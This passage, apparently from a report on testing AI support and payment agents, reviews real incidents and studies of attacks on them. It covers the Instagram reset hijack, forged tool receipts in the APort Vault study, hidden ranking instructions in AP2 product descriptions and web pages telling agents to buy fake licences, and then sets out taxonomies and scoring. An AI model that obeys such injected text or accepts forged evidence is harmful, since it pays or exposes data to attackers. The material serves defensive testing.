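Reports also conflict on whether the attack defeated two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. An early article, The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, reported that the attackers bypassed it entirely. Meta wrote that an attacker could log in only if the owner had not turned it on. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video agreed with Meta, and they had little reason to play down their own method. But Android Authority reported that the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong had lost a secondary account despite having two-factor authentication enabled.

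Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that attackers could request a password reset on a protected account but could not then take it over, which reconciles most of this. An owner who received unexpected reset messages, or found her password changed, might well conclude that the attacker had got past the second factor. This doesn't explain Wong's case if the account really was lost, though the attacker may have used another method. On balance, the evidence favours Meta's version but doesn't rule out exceptions.

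The disagreement matters to testers because it depends on what counts as a successful attack. A tester who had used a test account with two-factor authentication turned on, and had counted only completed logins, would have recorded a failed attack and missed the bug.

The size of the incident varies in the same way, because any of three numbers could be defended as the count of successful attacks. Isaac and Tan, citing Meta's internal documents, report that roughly 34,000 accounts were affected. Attackers breached about 20,000 of them and changed the usernames on more than 3,500. Isaac and Tan do not explain how affected accounts differed from breached ones, though resets blocked by a second factor would account for some of the difference.

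For the support agent's reset tool, the best event to count as a successful attack is the agent sending a reset link to someone who has not shown that they own the account. This is the earliest event that the shop's policy forbids. The shop has already failed by then, and only the customer's own precautions can protect her. The tester can report later logins and thefts separately.

### APort Vault

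The Instagram case is a single failure, reconstructed from videos and letters. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) set out to measure how much protection an enforcement check adds across thousands of attacks. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check and ran the study alone, so the favourable results need closer scrutiny than usual. Readers can recompute the main figures from the public data and scoring code, although some transcripts are withheld.

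The attacks came from a public contest that ran from March to August 2026, although nearly all arrived in one week in March. Contestants chatted with an AI payment agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it send money it should not. The prizes totalled $6,500, but nobody won the $5,000 prize for the hardest level. Uchibeke had 4,371 attacks left after removing empty entries and a few that contained personal information.

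Uchibeke then replayed each of the 4,371 attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model received the attack in two forms, the contestant's final message alone and the full sequence of messages. Each form ran once with the model alone, where the bank carried out any valid transfer the model submitted, and once with the enforcement check, where every transfer first had to satisfy the written policy. Of the 244,776 planned runs, 225,964 finished.

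There were five policies, and each attack ran only under the one its author had faced in the contest. The table gives the share of runs without the check in which the model requested a transfer.

| Level | What the policy allows | Runs | Runs with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 19,594 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three listed recipients, up to $2,500 | 25,901 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One listed recipient, up to $500, with a daily cap | 15,969 | 0.1% |
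| 4 | One listed recipient, up to $1,000, with caps and an audit code | 34,972 | 79.4% |
| 5 | No payments at all | 22,320 | 25.3% |

Only levels 2 to 4 can show whether an attack broke a policy that also permits some payments. At level 1 every recipient is acceptable. At level 5 the instructions tell the model to call the transfer tool and say that a guard will intercept the call, so a model that requests a transfer is following its instructions.

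### Five events in place of one

Uchibeke recorded five events for each run instead of a single verdict:

1. Request. The model calls the transfer tool.
2. Successful payment. The simulated bank carries out the transfer. It turns down invalid amounts and transfers larger than the balance, so a few requests end here.
3. Policy decision. The check allows or denies the call. This event exists only in runs with the check.
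4. Recipient on the allowed list. The address that the model named is one the policy approves.
5. Unpermitted transfer. A payment goes through to a recipient that the policy does not permit or, at level 5, to anyone.

At Level 4, 27,757 of the 34,972 runs (79.4%) contained a request but only 25 contained an unpermitted transfer, which is why the events need separate counts. The model is instructed at that level to process transfers that carry a valid audit code, stay within the limit and go to an approved recipient. The account history shows earlier payments to the one approved address, and a verification tool confirms it. When a contestant's message asked for a payment, the model usually paid that address, as its instructions allowed.

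The models behaved similarly on the same 1,293 level 4 messages. Request rates ranged from 71.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 84.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all 14 models made a request in response to 809 of the messages. Every one of those requests led to a payment to the approved address.

For levels 2 to 4 combined, the attack success rate of the models alone is 37.1% if success means a request and 0.18% if it means an unpermitted transfer, a difference of about 200 times from the same runs. The contest's definition of a win was also ambiguous, because it rewarded a successful payment, which could go to an approved recipient.

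### What the check changed

At levels 2 to 4, the models alone made unpermitted transfers in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check in place, they made none in 69,297 runs, and Uchibeke puts the upper bound at 0.38% per contest session. More runs finished without the check than with it, so the fairest comparison uses the 68,970 cases in which the same model received the same attack in the same form under both conditions. In those cases, the models made unpermitted transfers in 105 without the check and in none with it.

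Payments still went through in 25,370 of the runs with the check, so the result was not due to blocking all payments. The check denied only 187 of the 25,640 calls that reached it, 148 of them because the recipient was not on the list. It also did not make the models more careful, since in the matched cases they made 25,362 transfer requests without the check and 25,420 with it.

However, the zero is less impressive than the number of runs suggests. The check compares the recipient with a list, and the scoring is based on whether the money went to someone on that same list, so a program that does the comparison correctly must score zero. Uchibeke accepts this about level 5, where the policy forbids all payments, but it is almost as true of levels 2 to 4. The runs do provide evidence that the program made no errors, such as misreading an oddly written address, in 25,640 calls that 14 models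 made under attack, and that no call bypassed it.

A company cannot assume that the second finding holds for its own system. Instagram's missing safeguard was a similarly simple check, comparing the address in a request with the address on file, and it failed because the software did not properly apply it to requests from the recovery tool. Uchibeke's figures describe a rule that the software always applies, so a company that buys the same check still needs a system test to find out whether its own software applies it every time. Uchibeke makes a similar point, listing the ways such checks fail: the policy is wrong, the permission is too broad, a request can bypass the check, or nobody can express the decision as a rule.

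Uchibeke tested a local copy of the check. It agreed with the online service on all 100 sample cases, but at level 4 it required a code that the published policy does not enforce. The zero at level 4 therefore applies only to the local copy.

Results for a model are just as hard to generalise. Five of the 14 models made no unpermitted transfers at levels 2 to 4, but a company that picked one of them would still need a check, because few attacks worked on more than one or two models. Of 2,809 attacks replayed in full, 73 succeeded against at least one model and only one succeeded against as many as five. Changing models would probably stop a known attack, but that would be little evidence about the next one.

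The "model alone" tests sometimes also involved filters that the companies running the models apply to incoming messages. These filters blocked 582 runs before the attack reached the model, 538 of them with GPT-6 Astra. Astra made no payment requests at level 1, which Uchibeke attributes partly to the filter. A company that uses the same model with different filtering could get a different result.

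### Forged receipts

Most of the 140 unpermitted transfers came from contestants faking the output of the tool that the bank's agent used to verify recipients. They typed a message in which they claimed the tool had already run and approved the payee. Uchibeke found 103 such attempts, from eight contest sessions, all at level 2.

When the models received the full conversations, the forged receipts produced unpermitted transfers in 111 of 1,441 runs, or 7.7%. When the models received only the final message, the receipts produced one such transfer in 532 runs. This second set has fewer runs, presumably because the forgery often came before the final message. The attack succeeded against seven of the 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and both DeepSeek models. With the check in place, the same attempts produced no unpermitted transfers in 1,234 runs.

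The trick supplied false evidence that a step in the policy was complete, rather than asking the model to ignore the policy. A model that accepted the evidence was still following the policy, but based on false information. The check was immune because it looked up the recipient on the list without reading the conversation, and a receipt typed by a customer could not change the list. If the support agent had to confirm that returned goods had reached the warehouse before it paid, a shop could get the same protection by having the check look up the return in the warehouse's own records.

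Few people were behind the 140 transfers, which trace back to 24 of the 790 contest sessions at levels 2 to 4. One session accounts for 67 of the transfers. A single idea can produce many successes when it is replayed on 14 models.

### Scoring by action and scoring by judge

Uchibeke counted unpermitted transfers with a program that read the executed tool calls. Many studies of attacks on language models instead use an AI judge, a second model that reads the conversation and decides whether the attack worked. Uchibeke also ran two judges, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Grok 4.6, to see how well they did.

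Grok found 99.1% of the outcomes that the program had confirmed and raised three false alarms. Mistral found 64.4%, missing 3,356, and raised 139 false alarms. A tester who relied on Mistral alone would have seen no sign in the results that it had missed any. Judging accounted for almost half of the text that the study's models processed and produced.

Those percentages cover far more than the 140 policy failures. If 3,356 is 35.6% of the total, there were about 9,400 confirmed outcomes. Nearly all of them must come from levels 1 and 5, where the program counted every executed transfer. The two judges agreed almost perfectly at level 1, so most of Mistral's misses must be at level 5. This may be because 3,683 of the 5,362 payments there went to the bank's own mailboxes, which a reader might not regard as theft. If so, Mistral was partly applying a different definition of success. A judge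 that applies the wrong definition gives testers a wrong count, as does one that misreads the conversation.

Uchibeke also measured how far the judges agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.772 overall, 0.521 at level 5 and 0.167 at level 3. The level 3 value is very low, but it is based on few positive cases, since the models alone made payment requests in only 13 of 15,969 runs at that level. When nearly every case is negative, a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa sharply.

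Reading the executed action avoids these problems and also catches cases like the Delta passenger's, in which the conversation and the action differed. But it detects only violations that appear in the record. A payment to a recipient on the allowed list may still be fraudulent. The contestant may have invented the business reason or had no right to ask, and Uchibeke did not try to judge either.

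This gap is large for a shop. A customer who falsely claims that his coffee grinder arrived broken gets a refund of less than $500 on a real order, on his own account, to his own card. Every field in the tool call is valid, so a program that read only the tool calls would report no unpermitted actions, even if the agent believed every false claim.

The tester can close much of the gap because she invents the cases. She decides that the grinder in her test order works, writes down before the test that the policy forbids a refund, and then checks the payment log. If $180 was paid out, the attack succeeded, and nobody has to interpret the conversation. This method needs both the executed action and the facts the tester planted, whereas Uchibeke was replaying other people's attacks and had only the action.

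Some harms involve no tool call. If the support agent tells a stranger which email address is on a customer's account, the only evidence is the conversation, so someone has to read it. An AI judge may be the only affordable way to review thousands of conversations, but the tester should first compare its verdicts with human verdicts on a sample. Uchibeke planned such a comparison on about 300 runs but did not complete it, so how well the two AI judges agree with human readers is still unknown.

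### What a perfect score can hide

The study contains no legitimate requests, because every message came from a contestant who was trying to win. The check allowed 99.27% of the calls that reached it at levels 2 to 4, but, as Uchibeke acknowledges, that share does not measure how well it would serve honest customers. A check that also blocked half of all honest payments could have had the same score of zero. To measure the effect on honest customers, a tester has to run ordinary requests through the same system and report the false refusal rate (the share of legitimate requests that the agent refuses) alongside the attack success rate.

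The rule had an unusually small downside in the simulated bank, which could only ever pay one person at levels 3 and 4. The support agent can come close to this for refunds by paying only the card used for the order, but it would then turn away honest customers who have since cancelled that card. The conflict between stopping attackers and serving honest users is sharper for credential resets. Sending the reset link only to the email address on file would have stopped the Instagram takeovers, but it would also lock out every owner who has lost access to that mailbox, which is why many people use a recovery tool in the first place.

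## The kinds of attack

An attack success rate also depends on which attacks the tester tries. In Uchibeke's study, a tester who replayed only the forged receipts, as full conversations, would have reported a rate about forty times higher than the rate for all attacks at levels 2 to 4. Testers therefore group attacks that work in the same way into attack classes and count each class separately.

Attacks on an authorising agent can usefully be sorted by the part of the decision they corrupt. An attacker can target the agent's tendency to approve requests, its instructions, its evidence, its choice among permitted options, its memory, the sequence of its actions or the software around it. An attacker can also try to make the agent refuse legitimate customers.

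### Willingness, instructions and evidence

An attack on willingness gives the model a reason to approve something it should recognise as forbidden. The attacker pleads, claims authority or says that time is short, but does not change the order record or the written policy. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and on day 45 a customer writes that she works nights, that a manager promised her an exception and that her rent is due tomorrow. The tester measures how often the agent refunds test orders that are too old to qualify. The tester should also send a plain request for the same refund, because an agent that grants it has misread the policy rather than been persuaded.

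An attack on instructions is called prompt injection, and it can be direct or indirect. To test indirect injection, the tester might submit a claim that the policy forbids and attach a receipt with a hidden instruction to pay because the return is already approved. She compares the number of refunds with the number made for the same receipt without the hidden text. She needs to count direct injections separately because a filter on uploaded files would not affect them.

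An attack on evidence falsifies the information an agent relies on without changing its instructions. Such attacks include forged documents, synthetic faces and voices, and fabricated tool results. For example, a stranger uploads a computer-generated scan of an identity card in the account owner's name and asks for a reset. The tester counts the resets that the agent grants to people she knows do not own the account. A model that follows the policy perfectly can still fail this test, because the policy requires it to accept an identity card.

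Fabricated tool results are easy to overlook because they look like the system's own output. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional travel agent that accepts a false record of payment and books the flight.

### Choice, memory and sequence

An attack on choice steers the agent towards one of several options that the policy permits. Suppose the shop lets the agent offer a repair, a replacement or a refund for a broken grinder. A customer who wants cash could put the refund first in her message and mention the other two in passing. In the Magentic Marketplace experiments, a similar bias led models to accept whichever offer arrived first. The payment log shows nothing wrong, so the tester has to measure a difference:

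effect = share choosing the attacker's option under attack − share choosing it otherwise.

An attack on memory plants something that the agent stores and relies on later. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the model's long-term memory and was still producing wrong answers weeks later. If the support agent keeps notes on each customer, an attacker might get it to record that staff have already checked his identity, then come back a week later for the reset. The tester counts resets in the later conversation, so the test can detect this attack only if the agent's memory carries over from one conversation to the next.

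An attack on the sequence of actions splits a request that the agent would refuse into steps that it permits. A customer who wants $900 back for a coffee machine and its accessories could claim for each item separately. No claim would exceed $500, so no member of staff would see the case. To get a reset, an attacker might persuade the agent to add a phone number to the account, then offer that number as proof of ownership a few days later. The tester compares the total paid, or the final state of the account, with what the policy allows for the whole series. If the policy has no rule about totals, the tester has found a gap that the shop must close before anyone can count violations.

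### Faulty software and forced refusals

An attack on the surrounding software exploits a fault in the programs that supply the agent's inputs or that check or carry out its decisions. If Meta's account is right, the Instagram takeovers were attacks of this kind. The support agent's refund tool might check whether the shop has already refunded an order, but still pay twice if two requests arrive before either payment is recorded. The tester counts the forbidden actions that go through, including those from tool calls she writes by hand.

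Other attackers want the agent to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes injected instructions that forbid a model to use a particular tool. Everyone who relies on the model for that service then loses it. An attacker could also deny service to one person. For example, a thief who has taken over a shop account could deliberately fail the recovery questions until the agent stops accepting evidence from anyone, including the owner.

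The tester measures the false refusal rate on a fixed set of legitimate requests, with and without the attack. If the agent normally refuses 2 of 100 such requests and refuses 30 during the attack, the attack has raised the rate by 28 percentage points. The tester reports this figure separately from the attack success rates.

### Hidden text in a payment protocol

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested an attack that alters a choice without breaking any rule. They targeted Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is designed to let an agent buy something and prove that its owner agreed. The proof consists of three digitally signed records called mandates. The Intent Mandate states what the user wants, the Cart Mandate lists the items and the price, and the Payment Mandate authorises the transfer. The signatures would reveal any change made after the user approved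 a mandate.

The researchers built a working version with four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One shopped for the user, one represented the merchant, one processed payments and one held the user's credentials. All the data was synthetic. The researchers ran ten trials in each of three conditions, and in every trial the user asked for new basketball shoes for outdoor use.

Without an attack, the shopping agent ranked suitable products first in all ten trials. The researchers then posed as a dishonest merchant and hid an instruction in a product's description for the agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so those trials are weaker evidence that the instruction caused the ranking, although the product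 had never come first without it.

In the third condition, a malicious user typed prompts meant to extract other people's stored details. The system exposed another user's data in two of the ten trials and partly attempted to retrieve it in three more. In a typical failure, the system accepted the user's claim to be someone else and fetched that person's record without checking again.

The signatures remained valid throughout because neither attack tampered with them. A signed mandate proves that the user approved a particular cart, but not that the agent chose the contents honestly.

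The success rates of 100% and 20% need careful interpretation. Debi and colleagues counted a ranking attack as successful when the product was ranked first, whether or not anyone bought it. In their system, the user still had to approve the cart and could have rejected the shoes. An agent allowed to buy unsupervised would lack that safeguard. The study also covered only one shopping task and one model that is now old, and ten trials are too few to estimate a rate such as 20% precisely. It does show that both attacks can work on a system whose cryptography is sound.

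### Web pages that ask agents for money

Criminals already try indirect injection on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns that the company's researchers found. In one, a site posed as the documentation for a Python code library. Its owner had filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error would be likely to find it.

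According to text on the page, agents could clear the error by buying a $3 developer licence. The text appeared off-screen and again in metadata normally used to describe a site to search engines. The site offered payment by card or cryptocurrency, then generated a fake licence key. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar website.

The researchers built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a sealed environment with no real money. They tested it with 26 models, and four paid: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

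Four out of 26 is the share of models that paid, not an attack success rate. Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model, so a model that pays on one visit in five could have been counted either way. The test also does not establish why the four models paid. The visible page showed human visitors the same payment request, so the models may have followed the hidden instructions or acted on the false claim that they needed a licence. Running the same page without the hidden text would distinguish between these explanations.

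There is also no evidence that any real agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks these payments may have come from earlier scams. Amit Banker, a research director at the company, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a limit on each payment would give little protection, and the owner would need to limit total spending or who can receive money.

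The other campaign copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site described it as the authoritative address and instructed models to rank it first. Zscaler asked the same number of models which sites were trustworthy. When the researchers supplied the genuine site for comparison, no model accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it appeared alone. A shop can apply this result by giving its agent the real record to compare with whatever the customer sends.

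### What the public lists sort by

Several organisations publish lists of attacks on AI systems. These lists were written for other purposes, and none closely matches the decisions an authorising agent makes, though adopting one could save a tester time.

The NIST catalogue classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For language models, it mainly divides attacks by whether the attacker wants to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results (an integrity violation), extract private information or get around restrictions on misuse. These terms are useful, but "integrity violation" covers both a misleading summary and a stolen payment. The catalogue also covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, which excludes bugs in ordinary software, such as a missing comparison in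 a reset tool.

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025) lists the ten risks that more than 100 contributors judged most critical. OWASP is an open community that publishes guidance on software security. Its list includes both methods of attack, such as poisoning an agent's memory, and consequences, such as failures that spread from one agent to another. The table shows the nearest category in each list for attacks on an authorising agent.

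| What the attack corrupts | Nearest NIST category | Nearest OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Direct prompting, such as role-play | Agent Goal Hijack, loosely |
| Instructions | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| Evidence | Evasion, for faces; none for receipts | None for a customer's documents |
| Choice | Integrity attacks by indirect injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
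| Memory | Knowledge base poisoning | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| Sequence of actions | None | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| Surrounding software | Supply chain attacks, in part | Identity and Privilege Abuse, among others |
| Service to legitimate users | Availability breakdown | None, unless a failure spreads |

The biggest gap in both lists is false evidence from a customer, which is probably the oldest way to defraud a shop. OWASP's category for misplaced trust, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers cases in which an agent misleads a person. In Sotiropoulos's example, an agent tells a finance employee that a supplier payment has met every policy requirement, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. That risk matters for agents that advise a human approver, but a support agent that pays refunds itself can be deceived by the customer.

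MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which sorts attacks by what the attacker does at each stage. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as stealing credentials, and a technique is a way to achieve it. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the November 2025 version had 16 tactics and 84 techniques. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) includes techniques for discovering which tools an agent has and for poisoning its memory or the current conversation.

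One successful attack may use several of these techniques in turn, so they are a poor way to classify attacks for counting. They are more useful for finding steps that many attacks share. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and looked for "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely. MITRE also has a separate Fight Fraud Framework, which models how fraudsters behave (Cunningham, 2026). Someone testing a refund agent would probably need both ATLAS and the fraud framework.

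Biometric standards classify attacks by where they enter the system. ISO/IEC 30107-1, the first part of *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), states that someone can subvert a biometric system at any point, but it covers only attacks at the capture device, such as a mask held up to a camera. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) proposed a separate standard for attacks that alter the data flow, which can introduce a false image without showing it to the camera. Biometric specialists call these injection attacks, but they are unrelated to prompt injection.

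The support agent has no capture device, since customers upload files, so a forged receipt falls outside the presentation attack standard. It also falls outside the proposed standard, which covers only biometric data. A tester can still usefully mark the entry points by drawing the path from customer to payment and noting every place where outside information comes in.

### Drawing classes that can be counted

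A single rate for all attacks is a weighted average:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where r is the success rate of a class and w is its share of the attacks tried. Suppose hidden text in receipts fools the support agent 1% of the time and forged identity cards fool it 30% of the time. With 900 attempts of the first kind and 100 of the second, the overall rate is 3.9%. With 500 of each it is 15.5%, although the agent is the same.

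The tester chooses these weights, but a real attacker would soon put all their effort into forged cards. Each class of attack therefore needs its own rate and number of attempts. Biometric testers also report the worst class.

Separate rates only help if each attack belongs to one class. Many attacks could fit several. Take the stranger who tells the support agent that the security team has confirmed his identity and that the next step is to send the reset link. He is claiming authority, inventing evidence and issuing an instruction. One solution is to ask a fixed series of questions and let the first "yes" decide:

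1. Is the aim to make the agent refuse legitimate customers? Count it as a forced refusal.
2. Does it exploit a fault in the ordinary software? Count it as a software attack.
3. Does it rely on something the agent stored in an earlier conversation? Count it under memory.
4. Does it need several actions that the policy permits individually? Count it under sequence.
5. Does it contain text posing as an instruction from someone entitled to direct the agent? Count it under instructions, as direct or indirect.
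6. Does it contain a false document, face, voice or tool result? Count it under evidence.
7. Does it steer the agent between permitted options? Count it under choice.
8. Does it argue or apply pressure? Count it under willingness.

The stranger's message counts under instructions, as do the hidden product description in the AP2 study and the hidden text on Zscaler's websites. The AP2 attack changed a choice, but the tester records that outcome separately. She should also record any disguise, such as a rare language or a coded message, in its own column, because an attacker can disguise almost any text attack. A different order of questions might work just as well if the tester settles it before the test.

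Sorting attacks into classes after seeing the results can distort the counts. Suppose 100 attacks combine hidden text with a forged identity card, and 30 succeed. Counting them in both classes would turn 30 successes into 60. A tester who attributed every success to the forged card and every failure to the hidden text would add 70 failures to the instructions class, making the agent look better defended against injection than it is. The NIST catalogue lists some attacks several times because one technique can serve different goals. That suits a reference work, but adding up its categories would count those attacks more than once.

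Classes can also be too broad. The attacks in a class should respond to the same defence, so that an engineer can learn from the class's rate what to fix. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which a computer searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, whatever the rest of the request says. Such a string and a sad story both affect the model's willingness to comply, but they need separate counts because a filter for garbled text might stop the string and would do nothing about the story. At the other extreme, if every wording had its own class, each class would contain one attack, and a tester could learn nothing from its rate about similar attacks.

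Some attacks will fit none of the questions, and putting them all under "other" can hide a serious weakness. If that group has 1,000 attempts, and its only successes are 40 of the 50 that use one trick, the group's success rate is 4% while the trick's is 80%. The tester should describe every success in the leftover group individually and give any repeated method its own class. She then needs new attacks to measure that class, since she noticed the original ones because they worked.

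### Whether any list can be complete

Some critics would say that cataloguing attacks is futile, because nobody can list every text that might fool a language model. The NIST catalogue supports them, since Vassilev and colleagues call its terminology and taxonomy a starting point and warn that new defences often look powerful until someone tries an unforeseen type of attack.

The objection is right that a tester can't try every wording, but the list of things an attacker can corrupt is much shorter. The support agent decides from a limited set of inputs: the conversation, uploaded files, the shop's policy and records, stored notes and the results of tools. Its decision then passes through a known set of programs. A tester who can diagram all these inputs and programs can check that she has attacked each one. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a buyer cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention",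 a wording that no list would have included. But it was still a false claim about the facts, aimed at a part of the decision that any tester should have attacked.

A drawing can be wrong, for example if it leaves out one of Instagram's entry points for resets, so the tester should base it on the code and network records as well as the design documents.

The objection applies more strongly to the rates themselves. If 500 forged receipts all fail, the next one may still succeed, because an attacker can invent a forgery unlike any of them. The rate describes the attacks in the test and cannot be used to predict how an unfamiliar attack of the same class will do. A tester should therefore reserve part of the budget for people who ignore the list and try whatever they like. She should also judge whether an attack succeeded by what reaches the payment log or the account, so that successful attacks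 count even if nobody has classified them.

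## How strong an attacker the test assumes

A claim that an agent "resists attack" means little unless the tester describes the attacker they assumed. Suppose two testers each report that 1% of their attacks on a shop's support agent succeeded. One spent an afternoon pasting in 500 prompts from a public list. The other spent a month consulting the shop's policy and rewriting her attacks after every refusal. Her result is much stronger evidence that the agent is secure.

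For the support agent, the description should cover:

- Goal: whether he wants any refund he can get or a reset on one particular account.
- Knowledge: whether he has only used the chat window or has also read the policy and the code of the enforcement check.
- Access: whether he needs a paid order to start a conversation, and whether he sees anything besides the agent's replies.
- Tries: how many attempts he can make before someone notices.
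- Skill: whether he is a customer with a story or a specialist in attacking language models.
- Money: what he can spend on accounts, computing and forged documents.

### Attack potential

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Its evaluators rate an attack by what it demands of the attacker, which they call attack potential. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives points for five factors:

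| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find, develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; limits of two, three, four, five and six months score 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
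| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is what a developer shares with other organisations under a confidentiality agreement, "sensitive" knowledge stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. The window of opportunity is the access an attack needs. It is "easy" if less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product are enough, and "difficult" if the attacker needs a month or 100 copies. An attack gets no score if some other safeguard makes it impossible. A single $900 refund request would get no score, because the shop's enforcement check blocks it.

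The evaluator adds the five numbers. The total places the attack in a band, and the band determines which levels of vulnerability analysis the product can still pass. Common Criteria labels these levels AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

| Total | Attack potential required | Levels still passed | Levels failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 |
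| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 | None |

A product fails its claimed level if the evaluator finds even one successful attack that the level requires it to withstand. For example, a product claimed to meet AVA_VAN.5 fails if an evaluator breaks it with a 21-point attack. A product can still pass with known weaknesses if exploiting them takes more than the level requires it to withstand. The evaluator also searches more thoroughly at higher levels. At AVA_VAN.1 she searches public sources for known weaknesses, while at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 she works through all the design evidence according to a plan.

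These points come from the 2022 text, which matches ISO/IEC 18045:2022, according to Common Criteria (2025). ISO (2026) published a new edition in May 2026, and anyone who needs an official rating should use the points in that edition. The final draft, ISO (2025), made the guidance annex on vulnerability assessment a binding part of the standard. The scores may not have changed much, since GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, listed the same maximum scores for time, expertise, knowledge and opportunity in slides from May 2026.

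Biometrics has a different set of numbered levels, which come from a test programme run by a laboratory, iBeta, and have no fixed relation to the AVA_VAN levels. People often attribute them to ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, which defines no such levels. Companies that sell face recognition, for example, advertise that they have passed "ISO 30107-3 Level 1" or "Level 2".

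### Rating two attacks on the support agent

In one attack, a customer falsely claims in writing that a coffee grinder arrived broken. In the other, a stranger uploads a forged identity card to get a particular account reset. A former employee has told him which features of the card the agent checks, information the shop had kept within its identity team.

| Factor | Plausible story | Forged card |
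|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes: 0 | Ten days of preparation: 2 |
| Expertise | None: 0 | Familiar with identity checks: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Anyone can shop and chat: 0 | A few conversations in one day: 1 |
| Equipment | A phone: 0 | Ordinary image software: 0 |
| Total | 0 | 13 |

If both attacks work, the agent fails every level because the story worked, no matter how difficult the forgery was. If only the forgery works, the agent could still pass AVA_VAN.2.

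The forgery's rating depends on fine judgements. If the shop also shares its list of checks with an outside supplier under a confidentiality agreement, knowledge falls to 3 points and the total to 9, which is Basic. If instead the forger needs specialised equipment, the total rises to 17, which is Moderate. A tester should publish all five scores with her reasons, because the band alone doesn't show these choices. Common Criteria warns that the values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology.

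The scoring table has no row for the number of tries, which mostly counts as time. Common Criteria gives the example of an attacker guessing a pass number of four different digits, excluding runs such as 4567. There are 5,026 possibilities, so he needs 2,513 guesses on average. A lock after repeated failures limits him to 60 guesses an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours and scores 1 point. Likewise, if a story fools the support agent one time in fifty and the attacker tries it ten times a day, he can expect to wait five days, which also scores only 1 point.

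The attacker's goal doesn't add points either. Common Criteria discusses motivation but says it is hard to turn into a probability of attack, so whoever commissions the evaluation chooses a level that suits what the product protects. The shop might reasonably require a higher level for resets than for refunds.

A single total works poorly when one person finds an attack and thousands reuse it. An expert who needs three months to discover a wording that always wins a refund scores 16 points, or Moderate, while anyone who then copies it from a forum scores 0. According to GlobalPlatform's slides, evaluators of smart cards score identification (finding the attack) separately from exploitation (using it), and testers of authorising agents could do the same. The slides also describe multi-part attacks as "not really considered", which is a serious gap for an agent that someone can defeat through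 a sequence of permitted steps.

Specialists have adapted the method to other products. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, interprets it for devices such as the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. The work for AI is at an earlier stage. The Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) lists ISO projects on applying attack potential to deep learning and on evaluating AI functions. Until there is an agreed version for AI, a shop can use the points to compare attacks on its own agent, but can't count on them matching another company's.

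### Fixed and adaptive attacks

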